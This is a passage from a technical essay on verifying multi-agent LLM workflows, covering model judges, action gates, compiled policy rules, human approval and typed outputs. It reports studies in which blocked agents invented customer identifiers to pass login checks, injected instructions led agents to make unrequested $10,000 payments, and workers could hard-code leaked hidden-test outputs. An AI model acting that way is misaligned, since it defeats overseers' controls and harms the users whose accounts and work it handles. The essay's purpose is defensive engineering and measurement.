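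The result also depends on accurate evidence and correct rules. In a test where a model judged written evidence, the agent reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of tasks with the full system and 4.2% without it. Requiring a second judgment that agreed with the first reduced the rate to 0.8% and added 1.2 model calls per task. In another test, a model had written the rules from a regulation on clinical trials. The rules omitted a certificate that extends the reporting deadline, and 55 of 70 unsupported conclusions involved that certificate.

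### Another model as judge

Some questions require judgment, such as whether a login check is strong enough. If no person is available, another model has to decide. Advani tested five models as judges of completed customer-service runs, with several kinds of prompt. Even with the full task specification, none had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of real from false successes. The judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete, whether or not the agent had succeeded. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer judges may do better.

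*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two common errors in frontier judges. They may accept partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, or reject work for lacking something nobody asked for. An operator can reduce the first error by splitting a broad question into smaller ones, such as whether each handler calls the login check before it reads any data.

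A judge is most useful when it has evidence the worker missed or ignored. Wang and colleagues concluded that a set of controls, including independent judges that read such evidence, could have addressed most of the failures they studied. They based this on a model's reading of the transcripts and didn't run the judges to test it.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose workers produce 100 findings, of which 70 are right. A checker accepts 95% of the right findings and 20% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 66.5 right findings and 6 wrong ones on average, so about 92% of the accepted findings are right. A second checker with the same accuracy may raise that percentage, depending on how often the two make the same errors. In the table, the orchestrator accepts a finding only if both checkers accept it.

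| Checking | Right findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| One checker | 66.5 | 6 | 92% |
| Two checkers, independent errors | 63.2 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Two checkers, error correlation of 0.56 | 65.0 | 3.9 | 94% |
| Two checkers, identical errors | 66.5 | 6 | 92% |

The correlation of 0.56 is the average that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. For the table, I assume that it applies equally to right and wrong findings. Each model chose the better of two responses with 91–93% accuracy, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The following formula estimates how many independent judges a group is worth, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

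```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
                 = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4
```

Ten judges based on smaller open-weight models (models anyone can download) had a lower average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Combining strong and weak models also gave more independent judgments, but it didn't always make the majority vote more accurate. A mixed group of eleven judges was less accurate than the three frontier models on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

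Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges from the Qwen and Gemma model families. On 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model.

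Some evidence points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures are hard to compare with a correlation, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each judge is wrong. Still, the results differ enough that an operator should measure shared errors on the actual task.

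More votes from similar judges may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) drew judges at random from a pool of eight models to check answers to mathematics problems. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. If 70% of the answers had been right, the share of accepted answers that were right would have fallen from 81.1% to 80.7%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so most votes on those answers would repeat the same mistake.

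To estimate how much a checker helps, an operator should test it on real errors made by the workers it will check. A checker that catches obvious planted mistakes may miss the plausible ones that workers make. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies questions about medical images, tests whether a model is more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, after adjusting for how lenient the model is overall.

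An orchestrator can also give too much weight to a model's brand. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that orchestrators adopted a risky response despite contrary evidence in 58.0% of cases when the agents had their true model names and in 69.9% when the names were swapped.

### Rejections, retries and cost

A useful rejection identifies which requirement failed and what is missing. "Incomplete" might lead a worker to rewrite its whole report, while "no result for file 7; lines 80–140 unread" gives it a specific task. The requirement also has to be achievable. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a model judge rejected all five plans it saw because they couldn't guarantee what a later search would find. No plan could have guaranteed that, so rewriting the plans was useless. Feedback can also reveal too much. If a rejection includes the expected output of a hidden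 test, the worker can write code that returns it.

Every retry gives a wrong result another chance to pass. If a checker has an independent 20% chance of accepting a wrong finding on each attempt, three attempts raise the chance of acceptance to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The orchestrator should therefore limit retries and keep the earlier verdict if the worker resubmits the same result. After the last attempt, it can decline to answer or refer the finding to a person. For the audit, referral is safer than discarding the finding, because a rejected finding may be a real security hole. In the example above, one checker rejects an average of 3.5 correct findings, and two independent checkers reject an average of 6.8.

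A badly designed gate can stop work that was going well. In an experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a gate required the model to write a marker at each step. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, usually before the task was complete, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The harness can avoid this problem by recording progress from its own events, such as completed tool calls.

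Programmed checks use little of a run's budget, but model judges can use much of it. If an audit produces 20 findings and each check takes 2,000 tokens, one judge uses 40,000 of the run's 100,000 tokens. A second judge that checks only the findings the first accepted would use about 29,000 more. The 10,000 tokens reserved in the earlier audit budget would not cover even the first judge.

Checking also takes time. When Mao and colleagues required verification before agents changed any files, the average time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds in one harness and from 132 to 187 seconds in another. An orchestrator can save time by running programmed checks first and asking a model to check only the results that pass.

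## Checking actions before they run

An orchestrator can send a bad report back to the worker, but other developers may read a bad pull request before it is withdrawn. Actions like opening a pull request therefore need to be checked before they run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on rules for agents and sorted them by when the check takes place. In nine of them, the time of the check was not defined.

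| When | Studies | Example in the authentication audit | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 15 | Reject a workflow script that opens a pull request without asking the developer | Can't cover steps that agents choose during the run |
| Before each action | 8 | Stop the call that would open the pull request | Can't cover actions that no agent has proposed yet |
| After the run | 6 | Find in the event log that a worker opened a pull request without approval | Can't prevent the harm |

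A workflow script provides a whole plan that can be checked before it runs. AgentProof, a tool described in the survey, converts a workflow into a graph and searches it for paths that break a rule. In its test, 55% of 18 workflows failed a rule about human approval, and the check took less than a second even for graphs with 5,000 nodes. But a script shows only that a worker will start, not which tools it will call, so those calls need to be checked when the worker proposes them.

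### A pull request at the gate

Suppose the audit has found a missing login check in file 3, and an agent has written a fix. The agent now requests this tool call:

```
open_pull_request(branch="auth-fix", target="main", draft=false)
```

The harness passes the request to a gate, which is ordinary code between the model and the tool. The gate first parses the call and checks it against the tool's schema, so a call without a branch name fails immediately. It then looks up the tool's rules. A tool that reads files might have none, but this one has three: all twelve files must have a result, the pull request must start as a draft, and the developer must have approved the change. The gate checks each rule against the call's arguments and the recorded state of the run, then returns one of four decisions.

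| What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| All three rules hold | Allow the call |
| File 7 has no result | Refuse, and return the rule and the missing file to the agent |
| `draft` is false | Repair the call by setting it to true |
| Only the developer's approval is missing | Ask the developer and wait |

If a check refuses a tool call, it should return an error with the reason, so that the agent can make a new plan. If it repairs the call, it should also tell the agent, or the agent will continue as if the original call had run. A developer's approval should apply to one exact version of the branch, for example through a hash of its contents. Otherwise, the agent could change the code after the developer had read it.

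AgentSpec, a small language for such rules, lets an operator choose whether a rule blocks, logs or redirects an action. According to Dantas and colleagues, it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took milliseconds per rule. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, applies the rules while the model is still writing its tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

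### Compiling a written policy into rules

A developer can write three rules by hand, but a company may have a policy document with dozens of clauses. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that uses a language model once to turn such a document into rules. An ordinary program then enforces the rules without calling a model. A rule for the audit could look like this:

```
type:       PRECONDITION
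tools:      open_pull_request
predicate:  user_confirmed
clause:     "Obtain the developer's approval before opening a pull request."
```

The predicate is a condition the program can test. A PRECONDITION rule blocks the tool until the predicate is true, while a FORBIDDEN rule blocks it for as long as the predicate is true. If a fact needed to test the predicate is missing, a PRECONDITION rule blocks the call and a FORBIDDEN rule allows it. The compiler therefore uses PRECONDITION rules where it can for clauses about approval.

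The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If a worker writes that the developer has approved the change, or reads this in a file, the approval predicate stays false. Each approval covers only one attempt, so an agent can't fail, alter the request and try again with the same approval. An orchestrator that resends an identical request with the same idempotency key after a crash would need an exception.

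The compiler works in four passes:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of predicates. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps only rules that a majority of the attempts produced.
3. A program checks every candidate for structural faults, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules with the policy sentence behind each one.

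The third pass needs only the rule, the tools' schemas and two tables. One table lists the tools that can make each predicate true or false, and the other lists the arguments each predicate reads. In one example, the model turned a retail policy's instruction to "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. This included the two lookup tools that perform the login, so no user could have logged in. The compiler detected this circular dependency and exempted those two tools from the rule.

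Other candidates demanded approval for harmless lookups, tested arguments that the tool didn't have, or required a login in a system without a login tool. Such structural faults affected 29 of 79 candidates for an airline policy and 7 of 53 for the retail policy. After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped minority candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work at all. A frontier model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so the checks are still needed with a better model.

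The compiler checks for circular requirements one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other. It also cannot determine whether a rule means the same as the policy sentence it came from. To find rules that are well formed but wrong, Yu and colleagues replay recorded runs of an agent that had no gate and count how many calls in successful runs each rule would have refused. In a telecom policy, "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" had become a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

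### Compiled rules and model verifiers

An operator can have a model judge each action instead of compiling the policy into exact rules. PolicyGuard, for example, turns the policy into a checklist for each tool. Whenever the agent proposes a change, a model reads the conversation and applies the checklist.

Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The agent, a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. They measured success with pass^k, the probability that k attempts at a task, drawn at random from those recorded, all succeed. For a task with n attempts and c successes, the formula is:

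```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)      (averaged over all tasks)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A task solved in four of five attempts contributes 0.8 to pass^1, 0.6 to pass^2 and 0 to pass^5. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, and pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts.

| | pass^1 | pass^5 | Verifier calls in 250 runs | Average time per run |
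|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 39.2% | 20.0% | 0 | 20.1 s |
| Compiled rules | 47.6% | 32.0% | 0 | 21.3 s |
| Model verifier | 47.2% | 38.0% | 347 | 37.1 s |

The model verifier's lead on pass^5 is three tasks out of 50, which is not statistically significant. Runs with it took 74% longer than with compiled rules, which needed about 3 microseconds per decision. However, Yu and colleagues wrote this verifier from the published description of PolicyGuard, so the original might do better. When the verifier used a locally run model, pass^5 fell to 16.0%, significantly below the compiled rules.

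The compiled rules also reduced the share of the agent's booking changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, as measured by a separate set of 16 hand-written rules. Part of the reason is that the agent made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. The gate refused another 226 attempts.

An agent that makes few changes can still score well on the airline tasks. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classes 24 of the 50 tasks as requiring the agent to refuse a forbidden change, so an agent that never changed anything might pass up to 48% of them. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B, the gated agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs and reached a pass^1 of 46.8%. In retail, where only 7 of 114 tasks call for a refusal, the gate did not significantly change the Gemma agent's pass^1, which went from 52.4% to 50.2%. The airline gains therefore probably came from the gate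 stopping forbidden changes, not from the agent completing permitted ones more reliably.

Code has an advantage over a model on questions of fact. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of actions that their hand-written rules had classified, and examined 77 disagreements. In 30 of them, the model was wrong about a fact that the record settled. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation period. The rules were wrong in 3 cases. Another 43 depended on interpretation, such as whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes, and one remained unresolved. Compiled rules suit dates, amounts and the order of steps, but somebody has to decide what an ambiguous clause means.

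### Guiding the whole workflow

A gate on the pull request can catch an untested fix, but only after the agent has submitted its work. PolicyGuide, a system by Kang and colleagues, intervenes earlier. A model first turns the policy into a graph of steps, which the team checks. Each time the user sends a message, a second model, the verifier, compares the conversation with the graph, finds the first incomplete step and gives the agent its next instruction. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph between messages, so the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct it.

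The three researchers tested PolicyGuide with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, and compared it with PolicyGuard, which they had developed earlier. The scores are pass^4, with four attempts per task.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide raised the average from 42% to 62%, but most of the gain came from telecom, and the differences in retail were not significant. These percentages can't be compared with those of Yu and colleagues, who used a much smaller agent and different numbers of attempts.

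In the telecom policy, 54.0% of requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with 4.7% in the airline policy and 3.6% in the retail policy. The agent has to diagnose a fault, give the customer an instruction and then check whether it worked. The customer carries out some of these steps on a phone, so the agent may make no change that a gate could intercept.

The airline results also show that a check can stop bad actions without helping the agent complete good ones. With PolicyGuard, the agent correctly handled all 24 tasks involving a forbidden change in every attempt, compared with 18 without a check. But it reliably completed only 5 of the 26 tasks that required a permitted change, the same number as without a check. With PolicyGuide, it completed 9 of those 26 but correctly handled only 22 of the 24 tasks involving a forbidden change.

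Both the graph and the separate verifier seem to matter. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 was 25.0% without a check and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. It was 32.5% when the agent had the graph in its own prompt but no verifier, and 35.0% when the verifier had the plain policy text instead of the graph.

PolicyGuide's guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation, and the agent can ignore it. PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorized change after each user message, then stops blocking until the next message so that the agent can recover. The agent can therefore make the change by repeating the call. For an action such as opening a pull request, an orchestrator would also need a check that blocks every unauthorized attempt.

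### Approval by a person

A person should make some decisions, but asking them to approve every action would make approval useless. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that overloaded operators approve every prompt without reading it. This is plausible, but Metere gives no measurements of how often it happens.

Metere's solution is to require approval only for irreversible actions by code that nobody has verified. An action is reversible if the runtime can restore the earlier state by itself, for example by discarding a file change that it still holds in memory. Sending an email is irreversible. So is opening a pull request, because closing it doesn't withdraw the notifications, and other developers may already have seen the code. Under this rule, the developer in the audit gets one approval request. Requiring approval for every file read as well would add at least twelve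 more.

The amount of checking then depends on the skill in use, which is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Metere defines four levels:

| Level | What someone has established | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Always |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of permitted actions | Only for actions outside the list |
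| Tested | The skill has also passed tests designed to make it misbehave | Only for actions outside the list; the runtime also compares its log with the actual effects and aborts the session if they differ |
| Formal | A tool has proved that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

Metere describes the last level as an aspiration. The operator assigns the levels before the session starts, and an agent can't raise a skill's level or edit the skill without separate approval. A signature alone doesn't raise the level, since it shows who endorsed the skill but not how the skill behaves. The second level has a similar weakness because it depends entirely on the reviewer's judgment.

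A person can also approve a whole plan at once. Before Claude Code runs a workflow script, it can show the user the planned phases and offer the full script to read. Whether it asks depends on the permission mode, according to Anthropic:

| Mode | When Claude Code asks |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accept edits | Before every run, unless the user has turned the question off for that workflow in that project |
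| Auto | Before the first launch only, and not at all while the "ultracode" setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Command line without interaction, or Agent SDK | Never, although permission rules still apply to the launch |

In the first of these modes, users can't turn the question off for a script Claude has just written for the current task. But in auto mode, one "yes" also covers later scripts the user has never seen. The ultracode setting makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task and, in auto mode, removes the first question too.

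The workers' tool calls still go through the usual permission checks even after the script is approved. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the workers' actions and doesn't treat instructions computed by the script as requests from the user.

### Harm that passes and work that stops

A gate that judges one call at a time can allow a harmful sequence. A worker may have permission to read a configuration file, and another agent to open a pull request. If the file contains a password and the second agent copies it into the pull request, the password becomes public even though both calls follow the rules. To prevent this, the gate would have to inspect the contents or track where the data came from.

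Yu and colleagues saw such a gap in tests with AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. Their banking rules allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. The gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 tests the agent sent the money to another recipient in the account's history. In one run with the Llama model, the agent made four payments of $10,000 to a known recipient, although the user had only asked a question.

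Blocking an action can also lead an agent to look for another way around the rules. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the login check. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as "Very Low" because it comes from one study with two open-weight models. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, by contrast, the share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. The difference could be due to the models, the tasks or the explanations given with each refusal.

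Rules can also be missing. The NOMOS compiler extracted candidate rules from only 6 of 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of 12 sections of the retail policy, and the gate can't enforce a clause that has no rule. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses that the compiler had missed. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result for AgentSpec, where a model wrote the rules for robot-like agents. Of the cases those rules flagged, 95.56% were unsafe, but the rules caught only 70.96% of all unsafe cases.

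Other rules are too broad. Under the airline policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but customers can still upgrade the cabin on those flights. The compiled rule blocked those upgrades. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations contained the same mistake, so the legitimate upgrades were counted as violations. Only a separate review of the refusals revealed the problem.

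Even a rule that works as intended can stop most of the useful work. In AgentDojo's tests with Slack, a workplace chat service, the rules allowed the agent to write only to people, channels and web addresses the user had named. The attack success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks required the agent to act on a link or channel it had found in a message, and the rules could not distinguish this from following an attacker's instruction. In banking, where users usually name the recipient or have paid them before, task completion fell by only 8.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

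The authentication audit could have the same problem. If a rule allows changes only to the twelve files the developer listed, the gate will stop a malicious edit to any other file. It will also stop an agent that has correctly traced the fault to a thirteenth file, unless the gate refers the change to the developer.

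## Types for the data that agents exchange and the workflows they form

A gate can check the arguments of a tool call because the call has a fixed form. A worker's report is usually free text, and the step that receives it may expect something else. A type describes which values a piece of data can have, and therefore what a program can do with it. In the authentication audit, each finding could have this type, written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

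```typescript
type Finding = {
  file: string                       // for example "routes/export.ts"
  line: number                       // where the request handler starts
  verdict: "checked" | "unchecked"   // does it check who sent the request?
}
```

A type checker examines a program before it runs and reports operations that don't fit the types. If a worker returns a list of findings, each with a `line` field, the checker accepts code that sorts them by `line`. It rejects code that uses the misspelled field `lines` or passes the whole list to a function expecting one file name. It finds these mistakes even in branches that no test has reached.

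The type checker can't examine a reply that a model hasn't written yet, so the harness validates each reply on arrival against a schema that matches the expected type. Once a reply passes, the rest of the program can rely on its type.

### From schema to failure

A Claude Code workflow script can pass a schema to `agent()`. The worker then returns JSON, a standard text format for structured data, instead of prose:

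```javascript
const report = await agent(`Audit these files: ${group}`, { schema: {
  type: 'object',
  required: ['findings'],
  properties: { findings: { type: 'array', items: {
    type: 'object',
    required: ['file', 'line', 'verdict'],
    additionalProperties: false,
    properties: {
      file:    { type: 'string' },
      line:    { type: 'integer' },
      verdict: { enum: ['checked', 'unchecked'] }
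    }
  }}}
}})
```

According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the schema before starting the worker, and the call fails if Claude Code can prove that the schema contradicts itself. For example, a developer might add `severity` to the inner list of required fields but forget to describe it under `properties`. No finding could then pass, because `additionalProperties: false` forbids every field that the schema doesn't describe.

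Otherwise the worker runs, and the harness validates its output. A finding without a line number fails validation, and the worker has to try again. By default, the call fails after five invalid attempts, and the error includes the last validation failure.

The schema covers only the data. The script is plain JavaScript, so a mistaken reference to `finding.lines` goes unnoticed until the script runs. Anthropic's sample audit script uses a schema only for the worker that lists the files, while the workers that audit them return prose.

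### Constrained decoding

Validation and retry leave the model free to write anything and reject what doesn't fit. Constrained decoding prevents the mistake while the model is writing. A model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe the constrained version, which sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero:

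```
p(next token | text so far, grammar)  ∝  p(next token | text so far) × allowed
```

Here `allowed` is 1 if the format permits the token and 0 otherwise, and ∝ means the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1. For example, after `"line": ` the model can write a digit but not the word "unknown".

In tests of six open-weight models, constrained decoding raised the share of replies in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%. It saves retries, but the provider or the software running the model has to support it, whereas a harness can validate any model's output. Constrained decoding also removes a useful signal, because a worker that doesn't know the line number has to write some number instead of failing visibly by writing "unknown".

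### Valid replies with wrong contents

Suppose the handler at line 48 of a file never checks who sent the request, and a worker returns this finding:

```json
{ "file": "routes/export.ts", "line": 48, "verdict": "checked" }
```

The finding passes because every field has the right type, so there is no retry. Another program could confirm that the file exists and has at least 48 lines, but a schema can't check whether the verdict is true. The schema above would also accept an empty list of findings from a worker that had read nothing.

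Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured such errors with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for JSON, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With constrained decoding, all were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. A wrong duration was the only error in 102 of the 104 incorrect entries. In one, the model scheduled a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

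Larger models also make these errors. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on filling in schemas from articles, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, matched the schema in 99.3% of its replies, but only 79.8% of its values were correct. The highest share of values any model got right was 83.0% for articles, 67.2% for documents and 23.7% for meetings.

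The scoring was strict, so the error rates include some harmless differences. "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and so did correct values in the wrong order. The team also works for JigsawStack, whose own model was among the 21. Even with these caveats, valid outputs were wrong too often for passing a schema check to count as evidence that a finding is true.

### Whether a format makes answers worse

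Ray's result suggests that a format can cause errors as well as hide them. Lee and colleagues tried to find out where the loss of accuracy comes from. Averaged over mathematics, science and logic problems, the six open-weight models they tested answered 61.5% correctly in free text. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and to 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it, so most of the loss came from requesting the format rather than from blocking tokens.

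This seems to conflict with Ray, who found a loss of 43.5 points from constrained decoding alone. But Ray's calendar test used one schema and a model half the size of the smallest one Lee and colleagues tested. Constrained decoding can also fail badly. With an XML grammar, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics because it wrote placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

Three of the four commercial models in the same study, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when the prompt requested a format. But *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that Haiku's accuracy on hard mathematics problems dropped from 88.7% to 52.5%. The two results are compatible because Fan's schema was long, with fields for the approach, each step and its verification, and 49% of the replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, accuracy recovered to 84.0%. In a separate test,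 a short schema with one field for reasoning did no harm.

Fan argues that a format hurts performance only when a task is already near the limit of a model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with and without the long schema, but two later runs with the schema scored only 60% and 63%, which makes the first result less reliable. Fan attributes the lower scores to a change in the provider's system, which is possible, although Sonnet's results in the other formats hardly changed. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems that was not statistically significant. Fan also cites a causal analysis by other researchers that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

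The studies agree more closely on the remedy, which is to let the model reason in free text and then format the answer. Lee and colleagues used a second call for the formatting and found significant improvements in 42 of 72 comparisons and significant losses in 2, though token use roughly doubled. The worst design forces the model to answer immediately with a tool call, which lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 60% to 10% in Fan's test.

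None of these experiments tested multi-turn agents. An audit worker normally reads files and comments on them before it submits its findings, so it has already done most of its reasoning by the time the schema applies. Keeping the schema short and leaving enough tokens for the final reply can help.

### Typing a whole workflow

A schema covers one hand-off. To check how the steps of a workflow fit together, a type checker needs a precise description of what each step does. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, provides one in the form of a lambda calculus, a small formal language in which programs consist of functions. The expression `λx. e` is a function that takes x and returns e. Liu adds five constructs for agents that ordinary functions can't express:

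| Construct | Meaning | Example in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| `lam p θ` | Call a model with prompt p and settings θ | Ask a worker's model what to do next |
| `tool[f]` | Run an outside function f | Read a file |
| `fixₙ e` | Repeat e at most n times | An agent loop with a limit of 10 turns |
| `mem e σ` | Give e a store σ that lasts between steps | Notes on the files already read |
| `e₁ ⊕ₚ e₂` | Choose between e₁ and e₂ at random, with probability p | Pick one of two models |

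Six more, such as conditions, pairs and sequences of steps, are shorthand for things the calculus could already express. One of them, `guard e P`, runs e and passes on the result only if it satisfies a test P.

The typing rule for running two steps in sequence is:

```
Γ ⊢ e₁ : A → B        Γ ⊢ e₂ : B → C
────────────────────────────────────
        Γ ⊢ (e₁ » e₂) : A → C
```

Γ is the list of variables whose types are already known, and `A → B` is the type of a function that takes an A and returns a B. If both statements above the line hold, so does the one below it. One step can therefore follow another if the first step's output has the type that the second takes as input. If `audit` turns files into findings and `summarize` turns findings into a report, the checker accepts `audit » summarize` and rejects the reverse order.

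In Liu's calculus, though, every model call has the type `Str → Str`, meaning it takes text and returns text, so `audit` and `summarize` can be composed in either order. To distinguish findings from other text, a developer has to add a guard that checks for the right form. The types also don't distinguish a tool that reads a file from one that opens a pull request; doing so would require effect types.

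Type safety in this calculus means that a well-typed workflow either produces a value of the expected type or stops at a failed guard. The proof shows that an unfinished workflow can always take another step unless a guard has failed, and that each step preserves the type. The proof holds for any model output because the type of a model call requires only text, so type safety does not rule out invented findings.

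The second guarantee is that loops end. Two rules define the loop:

```
fix₀ e v  →  v
fixₙ e v  →  e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v        for n > 0
```

The loop body e receives the current state v and a copy of the loop with one turn fewer. At zero, the loop returns the state unchanged. A worker with a limit of 10 turns stops after at most 10, whether or not it has finished. Since a half-finished state has the same type as a finished one, the orchestrator can't tell from the type that two files are still unread. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu describes the loop as getting stuck at zero, which would at least make the problem visible.

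Liu's written proof of the bound assumes that the loop body calls itself at most once per turn. An ordinary agent loop meets this assumption, but the typing rule doesn't require it. A body that called itself twice would still end, but a limit of 20 could allow more than a million turns. An affine type, like the one for Khan's budgets, could enforce the restriction.

The calculus also gives a cost bound of n times the price of the most expensive call. This is too low by a factor of up to two if each turn includes both a model call and a paid tool call, and Liu's test of the bound allows two calls per turn. In one example with a limit of 20 turns, the maximum was 40 calls and the agent made 15. Model calls become more expensive as the context grows, so the bound must use the price of the most expensive call the run could make.

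Liu checked the core proofs with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The Coq code has 1,519 lines and 42 theorems, including type safety and termination. The proofs assume that every model and tool call returns an answer, so they don't cover a provider that never responds. They also cover only calls that give the same answer each time. The list of machine-checked results doesn't include the cost bound or the program that translates real configuration files into the calculus. Liu tested that program on 125 cases instead.

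### A study of 835 configurations

Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file that names its model, prompt, tools and limits. Liu used the calculus to derive a lint tool, which searches these files for likely mistakes. For example, it reports an error if an agent loop has no action that ends it or has a turn limit of zero.

Liu ran the tool on 835 configurations from GitHub and found at least one error in 786 of them (94.1%). The most common errors were a missing action for ending the loop (483), an empty prompt (282) and a missing model (51). These configurations are incomplete but not necessarily faulty, because many frameworks let developers put the missing parts in Python code. One of these frameworks, CrewAI, defines its tools in Python and accounts for 53% of the sample. When Liu took the frameworks' own stopping rules into account, only 88 of the 483 loops had no visible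 way to end. Another 95 had only a turn limit, and the framework handled termination for the remaining 300.

Liu validated the findings in three ways. First, Liu introduced 42 faults into ten working configurations. The tool found all 42 and raised no false alarms on the originals. This shows that it can detect a missing field, which is a fairly simple task.

For the second, Liu picked 50 reported errors at random from projects that didn't use CrewAI and searched each project for the part reported missing. It was absent in 27 cases and present elsewhere in 23, a false-alarm rate of 46%. For empty prompts, 17 of 28 reports were false alarms.

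The third test let the tool also read the Python code, which removed 22 of the 23 false alarms. Of a larger sample of 175 errors, 89 remained, and all 89 were correct, but for the CrewAI projects Liu relied on general knowledge of the framework instead of inspecting each file. A correct report in these tests means only that something is missing, since Liu didn't run the agents to see whether they failed. The tests on real projects also don't measure how many faults the tool missed.

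### The order of messages

The rule for sequences checks one step against the next, but doesn't describe a longer exchange in which each side has several possible replies. Session types describe such exchanges of messages, with types such as "send a list of files, receive findings, end". Typestate applies the same idea to an object whose permitted operations depend on its current state.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, uses typestate to control which tools an agent can see. In Concordat, a Python library, the developer assigns each tool to a state and specifies where it leads. The audit could use this protocol:

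```
auditing  -- submit_findings   -->  reported
reported  -- ask_developer     -->  approved  or  rejected
approved  -- open_pull_request -->  done
```

The library checks the protocol before any agent runs. Every state must be reachable from the start and must have a route to a final state, here `done` or `rejected`. The library also checks agents that extend other agents. If someone derived a faster audit agent with a tool that led straight from `auditing` to `done`, Concordat would reject the new agent and print the path that skips approval.

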